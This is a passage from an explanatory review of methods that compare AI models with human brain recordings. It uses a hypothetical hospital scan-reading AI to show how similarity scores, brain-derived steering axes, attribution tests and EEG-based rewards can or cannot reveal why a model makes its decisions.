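The models that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall across more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The difference was clear for models based on BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of brain recordings. It was inconsistent when the other set was used, where the training had removed less of the match.

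This is good evidence that the match doesn't come only from features a model could do without, such as word length. But brain activity during reading reflects many aspects of language, so removing everything that predicts it could damage many abilities at once. A similar experiment with the hospital's AI might show that it needs some of the information that radiologists' brains also carry, but it would not show which information led the AI to flag a particular scan.

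### Prediction and explanation

*Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, describes a debate about whether deep neural networks that predict activity in the visual system also explain how it works. Some scientists and philosophers say they do, because a network can capture the main stages of visual processing even if many details are wrong. Others say the networks only predict, and that using them as explanations replaces one system we don't understand with another.

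Colaço and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from asking too vague a question. People who want causes described in detail will accept fewer networks as explanations than people who only want insight into general principles. A network might explain how people recognise objects but not how they see colour. Researchers also have to state which features of the network they attribute to the brain, because nobody thinks, for example, that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons.

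This debate is about using AI to explain the brain, but its questions are also useful to the hospital, which wants to use the brain to explain an AI. If the AI's layers corresponded to the stages of a radiologist's visual system, that would explain something about how both process scans in general. To explain why the AI flagged a particular scan, the hospital needs to know which features of that scan changed the AI's output.

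*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a philosophy blog post, discusses an argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. They say that if one network predicts human data better than another, this is not even weak evidence that it works like human cognition, because it could easily predict better even if it didn't work that way.

This goes too far if it means that scores never matter, since a model that predicted nothing would probably not resemble the brain. But the standard is right for the hospital. To find out whether the AI relies on nodules, as radiologists do, researchers need a test that it would probably fail if it relied on the label.

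### A comparison closer to the decision

One way to make similarity scores more relevant is to ignore everything in the internal states that doesn't help with the decision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, propose a method for this. For the hospital it would work as follows:

1. Find the weighted sum of the AI's internal states that best separates normal from abnormal scans.
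2. Use it to give each scan a single number, which is low for clearly normal scans and high for clearly abnormal ones.
3. Do the same with the radiologist's brain activity.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers, separately for normal and abnormal scans.

If the AI and the radiologist are both accurate, their numbers will be higher for abnormal scans than for normal ones, however they reach that result. The last step separates the two groups because looking only at abnormal scans shows whether the same ones are borderline for both.

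Noise lowers the correlation, so the researchers divide it by an estimate of how reliable the measurements are. They calculate the numbers separately from two halves of the recorded neurons, and from two halves of the AI's units. Suppose the two halves of the brain data correlate at 0.40, the two halves of the AI at 0.90, and the brain and the AI at 0.18. The corrected score is

0.18 / √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30

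Qian and colleagues applied the method to 43 image-recognition networks and to recordings from two monkeys that had seen 3,200 pictures of animals, cars, faces and other things. The networks' average score with the monkeys was 0.29, compared with about 0.57 between the two monkeys. Networks trained on more images, or trained to resist misleading changes to images, were no closer to the monkeys.

The method still depends on a decoder. The monkeys looked at the pictures without having to classify them, so the numbers describe decisions that a decoder could make from their brain activity, not decisions the monkeys made. The same is true of the AI unless its own output uses the decoder's weighted sum. This score comes closer to the decision than an ordinary similarity score, but it still assumes that the brain and the AI use the information as the decoder does.

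### Whether a mismatch is a fault

Among the 43 networks, those that were more accurate on a standard image test tended to be less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). If the hospital had chosen the network most similar to a brain, it would probably have given up some accuracy.

A low score can also come from the way similarity is measured. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to do known calculations. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even scored as less similar to each other than each did to a network doing a much simpler calculation. Simple features tend to take up more of a network's activity than complicated ones, and this affects the scores that representational similarity analysis produces. So the AI and the radiologist could process a scan in similar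 ways and still get a low score.

All four combinations of score and grounds are possible:

| | Acceptable grounds | Unacceptable grounds |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The AI relies on the nodule, as the radiologist does | The AI's internal states register the nodule, but it decides by the label |
| Low score | The AI relies on a real sign of disease that radiologists don't use | The AI relies on the label and registers little else |

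A low score should worry the hospital more if low scores are much more common among AI systems that decide on bad grounds than among other systems. Suppose 10% of systems rely on labels, and 60% of these get a low score, compared with 40% of the others. A low score would then raise the probability that a system relies on labels from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%. These figures are invented, and none of the studies described here measured the real ones. Without the real figures, the hospital can't tell whether a low score is a warning or only a sign that the AI is unlike a person.

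A very close match would also have a drawback. An AI that processed scans exactly as radiologists do would overlook the same tumours, so it would be of little use as a second opinion. Centaur may have the same drawback, because the training that improved its match with brain activity also taught it to predict people's choices, presumably including bad ones.

### Removing the label

To find out whether the AI relies on the printed label, an auditor could simply edit the scan. Take a scan with both a nodule and a label, and make three more versions by removing one or both. The AI's scores for "abnormal" might be:

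| | With label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| With nodule | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Without nodule | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Removing the label lowers the score by about 0.7, while removing the nodule lowers it by only 0.03 or 0.04, so the label clearly produced the flag. The auditor needs access to the AI and a way to edit images, but no brain scanner.

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows how poor a guide a similarity score can be to a model's decisions. The researchers used recordings from a brain area involved in recognising objects, taken from monkeys that had looked at pictures. They then added a small patch to each picture, in a position that depended on the object's category, and trained networks to classify the altered pictures. The networks learned to rely entirely on the patch, and their accuracy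 fell to about chance without it.

The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches, so they could not have used the patches. The researchers put patches close together for categories that produced similar brain activity and far apart for categories that didn't, so that the distances between patches matched the differences in brain activity. With this arrangement, these networks were as similar to the monkeys' brains as a network trained on the normal pictures. With other arrangements, the similarity scores were much lower.

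A similar arrangement of hospital labels could arise by accident, because categories often come in groups whose members tend to be alike in several ways at once. Cats and dogs, for example, are closer to each other in shape, colour and texture than either is to an aeroplane. If the sickest patients come from the same ward, their scans might share both a label and severe disease. An AI that grouped scans by label would then partly agree with a radiologist who grouped them by disease.

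The patch-reliant networks' similarity scores fell when the researchers tested them on pictures without patches. But the networks' accuracy also fell on these altered pictures, which revealed the problem without any brain data. In a later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović and colleagues recommend that researchers studying similarity alter images in ways designed to test a theory.

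Editing also has limits. Someone has to suspect the label first, and the edit may leave traces that the AI reacts to. Some features can't be cut out of an image, such as the many small bone changes that come with age. To find features worth testing, the hospital could use the AI's internal states to pick out scans that it treats as alike, then ask a radiologist what those scans have in common. Brain data might help by showing which of these scans the radiologist's brain does not treat as alike, but recording it would be much more expensive than asking the radiologist.

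### What brain data add to behaviour

Researchers can also compare people with AI by their behaviour alone. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who gave seven types of problem to human volunteers and to reasoning models. They timed the people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted tokens, the pieces of text a model writes as it works towards an answer, rather than time, because a model's speed depends on the computer it runs on.

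Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. This pattern also held across types of problem. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles that involve working out how one coloured grid turns into another took the most of both. Without recording anyone's brain, the researchers concluded that the models' approach to thinking is human-like in at least one important way.

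However, a model and a person can put similar effort into a problem and still reach their answers in different ways, just as two people can both find a puzzle hard while trying different methods. The models' written reasoning doesn't reliably show how they reach their answers either, since de Varda points out that it often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. The researchers still want to know whether the models represent information as the brain does, and brain recordings could help answer that.

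Collecting more behavioural data is not always enough to tell models apart. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) generated artificial judgements from several models in turn, then tested whether a standard comparison could identify which model had produced them. The comparison first adjusts each model to fit the judgements, which can make the wrong model fit best. Even with millions of judgements, it identified the right model less than 80% of the time. Fitting an encoding model's weights to brain activity is a similar adjustment, so using brain data doesn't avoid the problem.

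A few well-chosen cases can reveal differences between AI systems that many ordinary cases miss. Suppose two systems give the same answers on every scan in the hospital's archive, but one relies on nodules and the other on labels. A similarity score might favour either system for any of the reasons above. The two systems would disagree on a single scan that has a nodule but no label.

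## Using brain data to label a model's internal states and test its explanations

Researchers might use brain data to help explain an AI, either by labelling the model's internal states or by telling good explanations from bad ones. Neither use assumes that the AI processes cases as people do or makes decisions for the same reasons. But these uses help only if the labels describe what the states do in the model and the tests favour explanations that are true of the model.

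### A map of words made from MEG

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, tried to name directions in a language model's internal states. A direction is a particular way of changing all the numbers in a layer at once, such as raising the first a little and lowering the second a lot. The method has five steps:

1. Take MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories. For each two-second stretch, calculate how well the signals at each pair of sensors keep in step, and compress the results into 128 numbers.
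2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts those numbers from three properties of the words people were hearing: how common each word is, its word class (such as noun or verb), and how much it changes a GPT model's representation of the text. Average the predictions for each word. The result is a map in which every word has its own 128 numbers.
3. Find a small set of axes that describe the map. Andric used independent component analysis, which splits a mixture into parts that vary as independently as possible, and settled on 20 axes in advance. Each word has a score on each axis.
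4. Run the stories through a small language model, TinyLlama, and fit another regression, called the adapter, that predicts a word's axis scores from the model's internal states.
5. Steer the model by adding one axis's direction to its internal states while it writes, and see how the text changes.

The first step uses a measure called the phase-locking value. If φ₁(*t*) and φ₂(*t*) are the points that two sensors' rhythms have reached in their cycles at time *t*, the value over *T* time points is

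PLV = | (1/*T*) Σ e^(*i*(φ₁(*t*) − φ₂(*t*))) |

It is 1 if one rhythm always stays the same distance behind the other, and close to 0 if that distance varies at random. Andric used rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second.

Andric named each axis after the property of words it followed most closely. Axis 15 followed how common a word is, with a correlation of 0.51. Axis 13 separated function words such as "the" from content words, axis 19 separated nouns from verbs, and axis 2 separated words for living and non-living things. The adapter predicted scores on these four axes for words left out of its training, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.62.

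### Steering along the axes

The adapter has the form *f*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the list of internal states and row *W*ₖ holds the weights for axis *k*. To steer along that axis, Andric replaced *h* with

*h* + α*W*ₖ / ‖*W*ₖ‖

where ‖*W*ₖ‖ is the length of *W*ₖ and α sets the strength, from −5 to 5. At the steered layer, this automatically changes the adapter's score for the axis by α‖*W*ₖ‖, so a change in the score is weak evidence that the name is right. A change in the text is better evidence.

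Steering TinyLlama's layer 11 along axis 15 had the clearest effect, making the model use more common words. Andric compared this axis with two directions learned from text alone. One came from a text probe, a regression that predicts a word's frequency directly from the model's internal states. The other came from activation addition, which subtracts the average internal state for the 50 rarest words from the average for the 50 most common.

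The table gives each effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Direction added | Effect on word frequency | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Brain axis | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| Text probe | −0.30 | 0.45 |
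| Activation addition | 1.67 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Random direction | −0.02 | Not reported |

Andric argues that the brain data isolated something the text probe missed. But the text probe pushed word frequency the wrong way, so it is a weak baseline, and simple subtraction had almost twice the effect of the brain axis. The brain axis did produce more fluent text. Its direction was almost at right angles to the activation-addition direction, so the two must change word frequency in different ways.

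The axis names did not fit every model and layer. Steering along axis 15 had no detectable effect in GPT-2. In layer 4 of TinyLlama, it had a large effect on the adapter's score, but in the opposite direction to its effect in layer 11. Axis 13, for function and content words, was more consistent, with effects of 0.21 to 0.44 on the adapter's scores in TinyLlama, GPT-2 and Qwen2-0.5B.

### What an axis for word frequency can explain

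The brain recordings influence the map less than the method's name suggests. To reduce noise, Andric built the map from the regression's predictions instead of the recordings, so the recordings only determine how much each property counts. Two words that match on all three properties and appear among similar words therefore get the same place on the map, even if listeners' brains responded to them quite differently.

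Andric's own checks support this. When Andric rebuilt the map without word frequency, the closest axis correlated at only 0.19 with the original axis 15. Leaving out word class had a similar effect on the axes linked to it, while leaving out the GPT measure changed the axes little. Andric therefore describes the frequency axis as supervised, meaning that the researcher put word frequency in, and not as a discovery from brain data.

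Suppose the hospital uses a language model to sort written radiology reports by urgency. If steering the model towards rarer words made it rate reports as more urgent, it might be treating rare words as a sign of danger, which would be useful to know. But "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "osteophyte" (a usually harmless bony spur) could be equally rare, so an auditor could not tell from the axis which finding made a particular report urgent. The auditor could also look for this shortcut without brain data, by replacing rare terms with common synonyms.

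The axis for living things is more closely related to meaning. It still separated words for living and non-living things after Andric controlled for their frequency, length and predictability (*d* = 0.53). Andric did not control for word class, which was also used to build the map. Steering along this axis only slightly changed the share of words for living things (*d* = 0.17). In all these experiments, Andric measured general properties of the text, so the results don't show whether any of the axes affects a decision.

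### Steering towards the right answer

*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) steered language models on a task with right and wrong answers, using fMRI recordings of ten adults solving 70 logic problems. Some problems were syllogisms with invented words, such as "All blons are pink", and others were about order, such as who is slower than whom. People judged 86% of the conclusions correctly, and ten language models scored between 71% and 97%.

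The models' internal states accounted for roughly 58% of the explainable variance in brain areas linked to reasoning when both types of problem were analyzed together, but only about 7% within either type. Much of the match therefore came from the difference between syllogisms and ordering problems. These percentages are the squares of about 76% and 27%, which are ratios of correlations and so overstate the share of variance explained.

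To steer a model, the researchers took a problem that the model had got wrong and a participant had got right:

1. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the participant's brain activity from the model's internal states.
2. Calculate which small change to the internal states would most increase the similarity between the predicted activity and the activity recorded for this problem. If *x* is the internal states, *W* the regression's weights and *y* the recorded activity, this is the gradient of Sim(*Wx*, *y*) with respect to *x*.
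3. Make the change and repeat, staying within a set distance of the original internal states.
4. Check the model's answer every five repetitions, and stop as soon as it is right.

With enough freedom to change the internal states, this corrected every error in six models. However, the procedure must be given the right answer to know when to stop, and with only two possible answers, any change to the internal states that switches a wrong answer corrects it. The researchers also counted an error as corrected if any participant's data worked. Each participant's data alone worked for 52% to 86% of the errors. If three people's data each worked 70% of the time, independently, at least one would work in 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, of cases.

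The controls had the same advantages, though, and did worse. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the fMRI data with random numbers, or pushed in random directions, they corrected far fewer errors with small changes, so the recordings contributed something. A similar procedure also turned 1.6% of right answers into wrong ones with the smallest permitted change, and 37.6% with the largest. The researchers had expected some of this, because a person can answer correctly while their brain activity lies closer than the model's to the boundary between "true" and "false".

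The researchers then tested the steering on new problems, which is fairer because they couldn't stop steering when a model reached a known answer. They averaged the directions that had worked and added that average to the models' internal states. Accuracy improved in four of the six models.

They also fine-tuned ten models on the correct answers, with and without the brain data. Adding brain data raised average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, with gains from 0.5 to 6.4 points. Replacing the brain data with random numbers also helped, but less, and replacing it with the correct answers was no better than using random numbers. The largest gain, 13 points, was for one model on a type of logic problem absent from the training data, and it compares the best of five runs with brain data (83.7%) to the best of five without (70.5%).

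These results suggest that brain recordings can contain useful training information, though Karpov and colleagues failed to find any in their experiment with moral judgements. But the results don't explain any of the models' answers. A direction that corrects an answer has no label such as "overlooked the last premise", and it may be unrelated to the cause of the error. An investigator might similarly steer the hospital's AI until it stopped flagging a scan, without learning that the AI had relied on the printed label.

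### Predicting brain activity from an explanation

Researchers might also use brain data to test existing explanations. *Explanations of Deep Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri, 2025) proposes judging the validity of attribution methods by how well their scores predict brain activity.

Three language models, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2, processed stories through a ten-word window that moved forward one word at a time. Four attribution methods scored how much each word in the window contributed to the model's prediction of the next word. Each word therefore received ten scores, one for each position in the window. An encoding model then used these scores, in place of the language models' internal states, to predict the fMRI recordings of 147 people who had listened to the stories.

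Two methods based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly, gave the best predictions. They reached about 60% of the noise ceiling in the first areas of the cortex to process sound. There they outperformed the models' internal states, although they used only ten numbers per word, compared with 768 for GPT-2's. Internal states did better in areas linked to meaning.

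In 2026 the same researchers revised the study as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*. They now treat a match with the brain as a sign that an explanation is plausible, and no longer as a measure of its quality on its own. They leave to future research whether a match is related to faithfulness. They also added control predictors for the sound of the speech and the number of words spoken during each scan. Attributions still predicted some brain activity that these controls did not.

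Their view of the models' layers changed too. The early version reported a hierarchy, in which attributions for early layers matched early stages of language processing in the brain and those for later layers matched more advanced stages. In the revision, attributions for the last layer matched activity across much of the cortex, including areas that process sound, and there was a simple reason. The last layer gives almost all the credit for a prediction to the most recent word, so every word's ten scores are close to

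(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

Each scan took 1.5 seconds, and the researchers added up the scores of all the words spoken during it. For *n* words, the total is

(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, *n*)

This is just a count of the words. Rahimi and colleagues derived this mathematically and did not repeat their control analysis for each layer, but the example shows that an explanation can match activity across wide areas of the brain without containing any information about meaning. The last layer's attributions may be faithful, because these models make their final prediction from the internal state at the most recent word, but an unfaithful explanation that happened to count words would have matched brain activity just as well.

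### When the unfaithful explanation matches better

Faithful and human-like explanations differ most when an AI decides on grounds that people wouldn't use. Suppose the hospital's AI flags scans because of the printed label. One attribution method faithfully highlights the label, while another highlights nodules even though the AI ignores them. Researchers compare both with a part of the radiologist's brain that responds mainly to nodules. The scores might be:

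| Scan | Brain response | Faithful method's score for the label | Unfaithful method's score for the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule and label | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nodule only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Label only | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The faithful method's scores correlate with the brain response at 0.14, and the unfaithful method's scores at 0.99. If the hospital chose the method that matched the brain better, it would get reassuring heat maps that hid the problem.

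The test would favour the faithful method if the AI relied on nodules, as the radiologist does. So the test works only if the AI and the person use the same parts of the input. The full argument for explaining an AI with brain data relies on a similar premise, which the test was supposed to avoid.

The real study contains a possible example. One of its four attribution methods, erasure, removes or masks a word and measures how the model's prediction changes, much as standard tests of faithfulness do. Erasure matched brain activity less well than the two best gradient methods, so a ranking based on brain activity would have put a direct measurement of the model's behaviour below two methods that estimate it from tiny changes. This doesn't prove that erasure was more faithful, because removing a word can leave an unnatural sentence, and another word may supply the same information.

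The attributions explain the model's score for the word that came next in the story, which may not be the word the model would have chosen. The researchers used the story's word because the listeners heard it. If a model would have chosen "dog" where the story had "cat", the attributions explain its score for "cat".

Researchers could find out how an explanation's match to brain data relates to its faithfulness by training models to use known shortcuts, such as the printed label. They would then know which explanations were right and could check whether those matched the brain data better than the others.

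### Comparing brain areas, gaze and heat maps

*Explainable Emotion Decoding for Human and Computer Vision* (Borriero, Milazzo and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations of an image network with brain activity and eye movements. It used existing fMRI and eye-tracking data from 15 people who watched *Forrest Gump* in a scanner for two hours. One set of networks learned to recognise faces or emotions, such as fear, from frames of the film, and another set learned to do so from the viewers' brain activity.

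The researchers then applied two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, to both sets of networks. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The methods produced heat maps for the film frames and, for the brain decoders, an importance score for each brain area. The researchers scored how strongly the heat map highlighted the spot where the viewer was looking, then checked which brain areas became more important to the decoder when that score was high.

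The answer depended on the attribution method, since LIME and SHAP picked out different areas. For emotions, the correlations looked much like chance. The face task stood out with SHAP, but its highest correlation was only about 0.22. Borriero and colleagues found the maps of brain areas hard to interpret.

They suggest that faces occupy a particular spot in a frame, whereas the emotion of a scene depends on the whole picture and the sound. Gaze is also an imperfect guide to what information someone uses. In Bruno and colleagues' pilot study, radiologists looked straight at the target in almost half of the cases where they missed it. The importance scores describe what the decoder relied on, which may not be what the viewer's brain relied on. When three indirect measures disagree, it's hard to tell which of them is wrong.

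### Showing people what the heat map highlights

Another way to compare an explanation with human vision is to hide the parts of an image that the explanation treats as unimportant. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) kept the pixels that an attribution method rated highest, blanked out the rest and asked people to identify the object. If people normally use the remaining pixels, they should still do well and should find the same images easy or hard as when they see them whole.

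Accuracy alone is not enough. When people saw only the object, with the background removed, they were 93% accurate, but their accuracy on each picture correlated at only 0.38 with their accuracy on the full version. The background had evidently affected which pictures they found difficult.

The researchers could choose from 11 image networks and 12 attribution methods. The choice of method mattered because heat maps differed much more between methods than between retrained copies of the same network. To compare the methods, the researchers treated one network as if it were a person, with observable answers but hidden workings. They paired it with a network that gave similar answers and showed both the same masked images. In most cases, methods that gave the two networks more similar heat maps also led to more similar answers.

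The best method on average was Noise Tunnel Saliency, which combines gradients from several slightly altered copies of an image. Its average correlation with the networks' answers was 0.73, modestly higher than the 0.66 for the worst method, Deconvolution.

The researchers then tested 56 people, who saw each masked image for a tenth of a second and chose between two objects. With heat maps from the network whose answers were most like people's, participants were still about 84% accurate when they could see only 5% of the pixels. They did better than with Bubbles, an older method that reveals random patches of an image to find out which ones help. The heat maps also seemed to preserve which pictures were easy or hard slightly better than Bubbles did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their main advantage was that they needed far fewer trials than Bubbles, which had taken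 about 46,000.

Muzellec and colleagues used behavioural data from humans and recorded neurons only in monkeys, from a brain area involved in recognising objects. They trained decoders to identify objects from this activity. A network's answers on masked images agreed better with the decoders' answers when the masks came from Noise Tunnel Saliency than when they came from Deconvolution.

The hospital could benefit from masking if it gave the same masked scans to the radiologist and the AI. If a heat map highlights only the printed label, and the AI still flags the scan from those pixels while the radiologist can't make a diagnosis, the two are using different information. If the map highlights only the nodule, the radiologist will probably do well even if the AI had ignored the nodule. Evidence of the map's faithfulness therefore comes from the AI's response to the masked scan, not from the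 radiologist's success.

Comparing the heat maps of two networks has a similar weakness. An attribution method that outlined the main object in every picture, regardless of the network, would give any two networks similar maps. Scrambling a network's weights would reveal this problem, because the method's maps would barely change.

### Testing an explanation with new stories

A better way to test an explanation is to use it to predict what will happen in a new experiment. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes a method for doing this with brain areas, called generative causal testing:

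1. Take an encoding model that predicts how a small brain area responds to language, and find the phrases for which it predicts the strongest response.
2. Use a language model to summarise those phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation".
3. Use a language model to write new stories with paragraphs that fit the summary.
4. Scan people's brains while they follow the stories. If the summary is right, the area should respond more strongly to these paragraphs than to other text.

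Three people returned to the scanner for the new stories, and the paragraphs generally activated the intended areas in all three. The explanations were more reliable where the original encoding model was more stable.

The method can also narrow an explanation that is too broad. Three neighbouring brain areas all respond to places, and at first a story written for one of them activated the others too. The researchers then wrote stories designed to activate one area but not its neighbours. With these stories, they found that one of the three, the retrosplenial cortex, responds more strongly to place names, such as Tokyo, than to places in general.

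Generative causal testing explains the brain rather than the AI. It uses language models to predict brain activity and to write summaries and stories, but it doesn't examine why those models produce their outputs. It also shows only what activates a brain area, not how that activity affects what a person thinks or decides.

But the same approach could work on the hospital's AI. Suppose an auditor finds a unit that is most active for scans with a printed label, and proposes it responds to text. The auditor could make new scans with text in the usual corner, text somewhere else, and a plain white rectangle in the corner. If the rectangle activates the unit as strongly as the text does, the unit is probably responding to a bright shape.

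The auditor would then need to test whether the unit affects the decision. They could set the unit to its usual value for unlabelled scans and see whether the flag disappears. If the flag remained, the unit might be irrelevant, or other units might carry the same information.

These tests don't require a brain scanner, but an auditor could also use them to check a name suggested by brain data. For the model that sorts radiology reports, the auditor could write pairs of reports that describe the same findings, one in common words and the other in rare words. If the score on Andric's frequency axis changed as expected, the name would fit this model. If the urgency rating also changed, but stopped changing when the auditor held that score constant, the axis would help explain the model's decisions.

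## Brain responses of people who watch an AI decide or read its explanation

A hospital could use a radiologist's EEG as an alarm, holding back any AI verdict that the radiologist's brain responds to as a mistake. The AI doesn't have to resemble the brain for this to work, but the radiologist has to notice the mistake, and a decoder has to detect the brain's response in a single noisy trial.

### Recording and decoding the response

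An error-related potential is a brief change in voltage, usually a dip followed by a rise, that occurs within about a second after someone sees a mistake. People produce it without trying, so researchers hope to use it where ratings or button presses would interrupt the work.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, decoded it from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot that sometimes did the wrong thing. Their procedure was:

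1. Take the voltages from 32 electrodes and keep only rhythms between 1 and 20 cycles per second.
2. Cut out a two-second window for each outcome the person saw. At 256 samples per second, each window holds 32 × 512, or 16,384, numbers.
3. Label each window according to whether the robot had made an error.
4. Train EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, on the windows from 11 people. It learns which rhythms, at which combinations of electrodes, tend to follow errors.
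5. Give it the windows from the twelfth person. For each one, it returns a probability *p* that the person saw an error.

Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely above chance. The labels in the third step record what the robot did, not what the person noticed, so if someone looked away when the robot made an error, the window is still labeled as an error even though it contains no response to one.

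The simplest use of *p* is as a veto, where the system stops or reverses what it was doing when *p* passes a threshold. According to Kim and colleagues, most earlier projects worked roughly like this, acting only when the decoder was confident. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) points out two drawbacks: someone has to wear the cap whenever the system is running, and the response comes only after the error. The delay matters a great deal for a car but much less for a chest scan, where the hospital can wait a few seconds before releasing the report.

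### Training a robot arm

The other use of *p* is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. If it is rewarded only for finishing a difficult job, it may never finish and so learn nothing. Signals from an observer's brain could provide some reward along the way.

Kim and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red can and put it down in a marked place without hitting the objects around it. They gave each movement the reward

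*r* = 1 − *p*

so a movement with *p* = 0.8 earned 0.2 and one with *p* = 0.1 earned 0.9. They combined this with rewards for finishing the job and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of its attempts. It never succeeded without the EEG reward, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts when the researchers instead added a hand-written reward for staying close to a good path. Results varied widely from run to run.

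However, the EEG that the researchers replayed to train this arm had been recorded years earlier from people watching a different robot. If the recordings were unrelated to the arm's movements, the reward was mostly noise. If a program picked an "error" recording whenever the arm did something bad, the program had already detected the error, and the EEG only made that signal less accurate. Kim and colleagues could have tested how much the content of the recordings mattered by replaying them in random order, but they compared their method only with the other two kinds of reward.

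Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings in a follow-up that November, with a different formula:

*r* = *r*(task) + α(0.5 − *p*)

An undecided decoder (*p* = 0.5) now adds nothing, and a suspected error costs the arm something. The weight α sets how much the EEG counts. The arm also trained for longer, and this time it sometimes succeeded without any EEG:

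| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no EEG. The researchers think that a high weight amplifies the decoder's errors and makes the arm too cautious, and the arm did have the fewest collisions on average at this weight. But *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the earlier experiment, reports the best results at 0.7, the highest weight tested. The two experiments used different formulas and lengths of training, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a developer would have to find the right weight for each new task by trial and error.

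*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling* trained a model to predict an observer's EEG response from images of the road and used the prediction as part of the reward for a driving program, so nobody has to wear an EEG cap during use. A hospital could similarly train a model to predict radiologists' responses to the AI's verdicts. That would be cheaper than paying someone to watch, but the model could predict only the kinds of objection that radiologists had made before.

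Any such reward teaches an AI to avoid what looks wrong to the observer. If radiologists tend to object to correct flags on a certain kind of faint shadow, training on their responses would teach the AI to stop flagging it. The reward is also a single number, so it can make the AI less likely to repeat a verdict, but it contains no information about what was wrong with that verdict.

### Watching an agent with infrared light

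Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, tried fNIRS, which tolerates movement better than EEG. Twenty-five people wore a sensor on the forehead while they watched or steered a robot arm, a spacecraft landing on the moon or the bird in the game *Flappy Bird*. When people watched, a program performed well until a random moment and then badly for the rest of that attempt.

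Decoders had to tell from several seconds of recording how well the agent was doing. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right (*P*) with the share of bad behaviour that the decoder catches (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Decoder tested on | Two levels of performance | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The one person it was trained on | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The group of people it was trained on | 0.67 | 0.46 |
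| New people | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| New people, after training on a fifth of their data | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoders worked for people whose data they had been trained on, but performed at about chance or below for anyone else. Some calibration helped, but scores in the two-level task were still only slightly above chance.

Even the better scores may be too high. The windows overlapped, and the agent's behaviour stayed good or bad for long stretches. If neighbouring windows ended up in both the training and test data, a decoder could succeed by recognising when a window was recorded, as happened with the EEG decoders for images shown in blocks. That would also explain why the scores fell so sharply with new people. Other models estimated how far each action was from a good one. They explained about 80% of the variation in this distance for people whose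 data they were trained on. For new people, in the condition where calibration helped most, they explained 1% before calibration and 23% after.

Santaniello and colleagues haven't yet used these signals to train an agent, so the effect on its behaviour is unknown. Their participants described watching the spacecraft and the bird as "boring", which the researchers think may have weakened the signal. A radiologist who watched a mostly accurate AI for hours would probably have the same problem.

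### Reading true and false descriptions

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement produced by an AI. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 27 people as they read descriptions of photographs, some of which contained hallucinations. This is the most direct evidence on whether an observer's brain responses could reveal an AI's mistakes, because a model had actually made the mistakes and the researchers knew which ones each reader had caught.

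The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had described 60 photographs. The researchers took two sentences from each description, one accurate and one with a clear falsehood, such as an object that wasn't there or the wrong number of people. Participants looked at the photograph for six seconds, then read a sentence one word at a time, at 0.75 seconds per word. After the last word, they pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the photograph.

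They judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They recognized 86% to 91% of the false sentences, depending on the kind of falsehood. Together, these rates imply that each person missed about 7 of the 60 false sentences and wrongly rejected about a fifth of the accurate ones.

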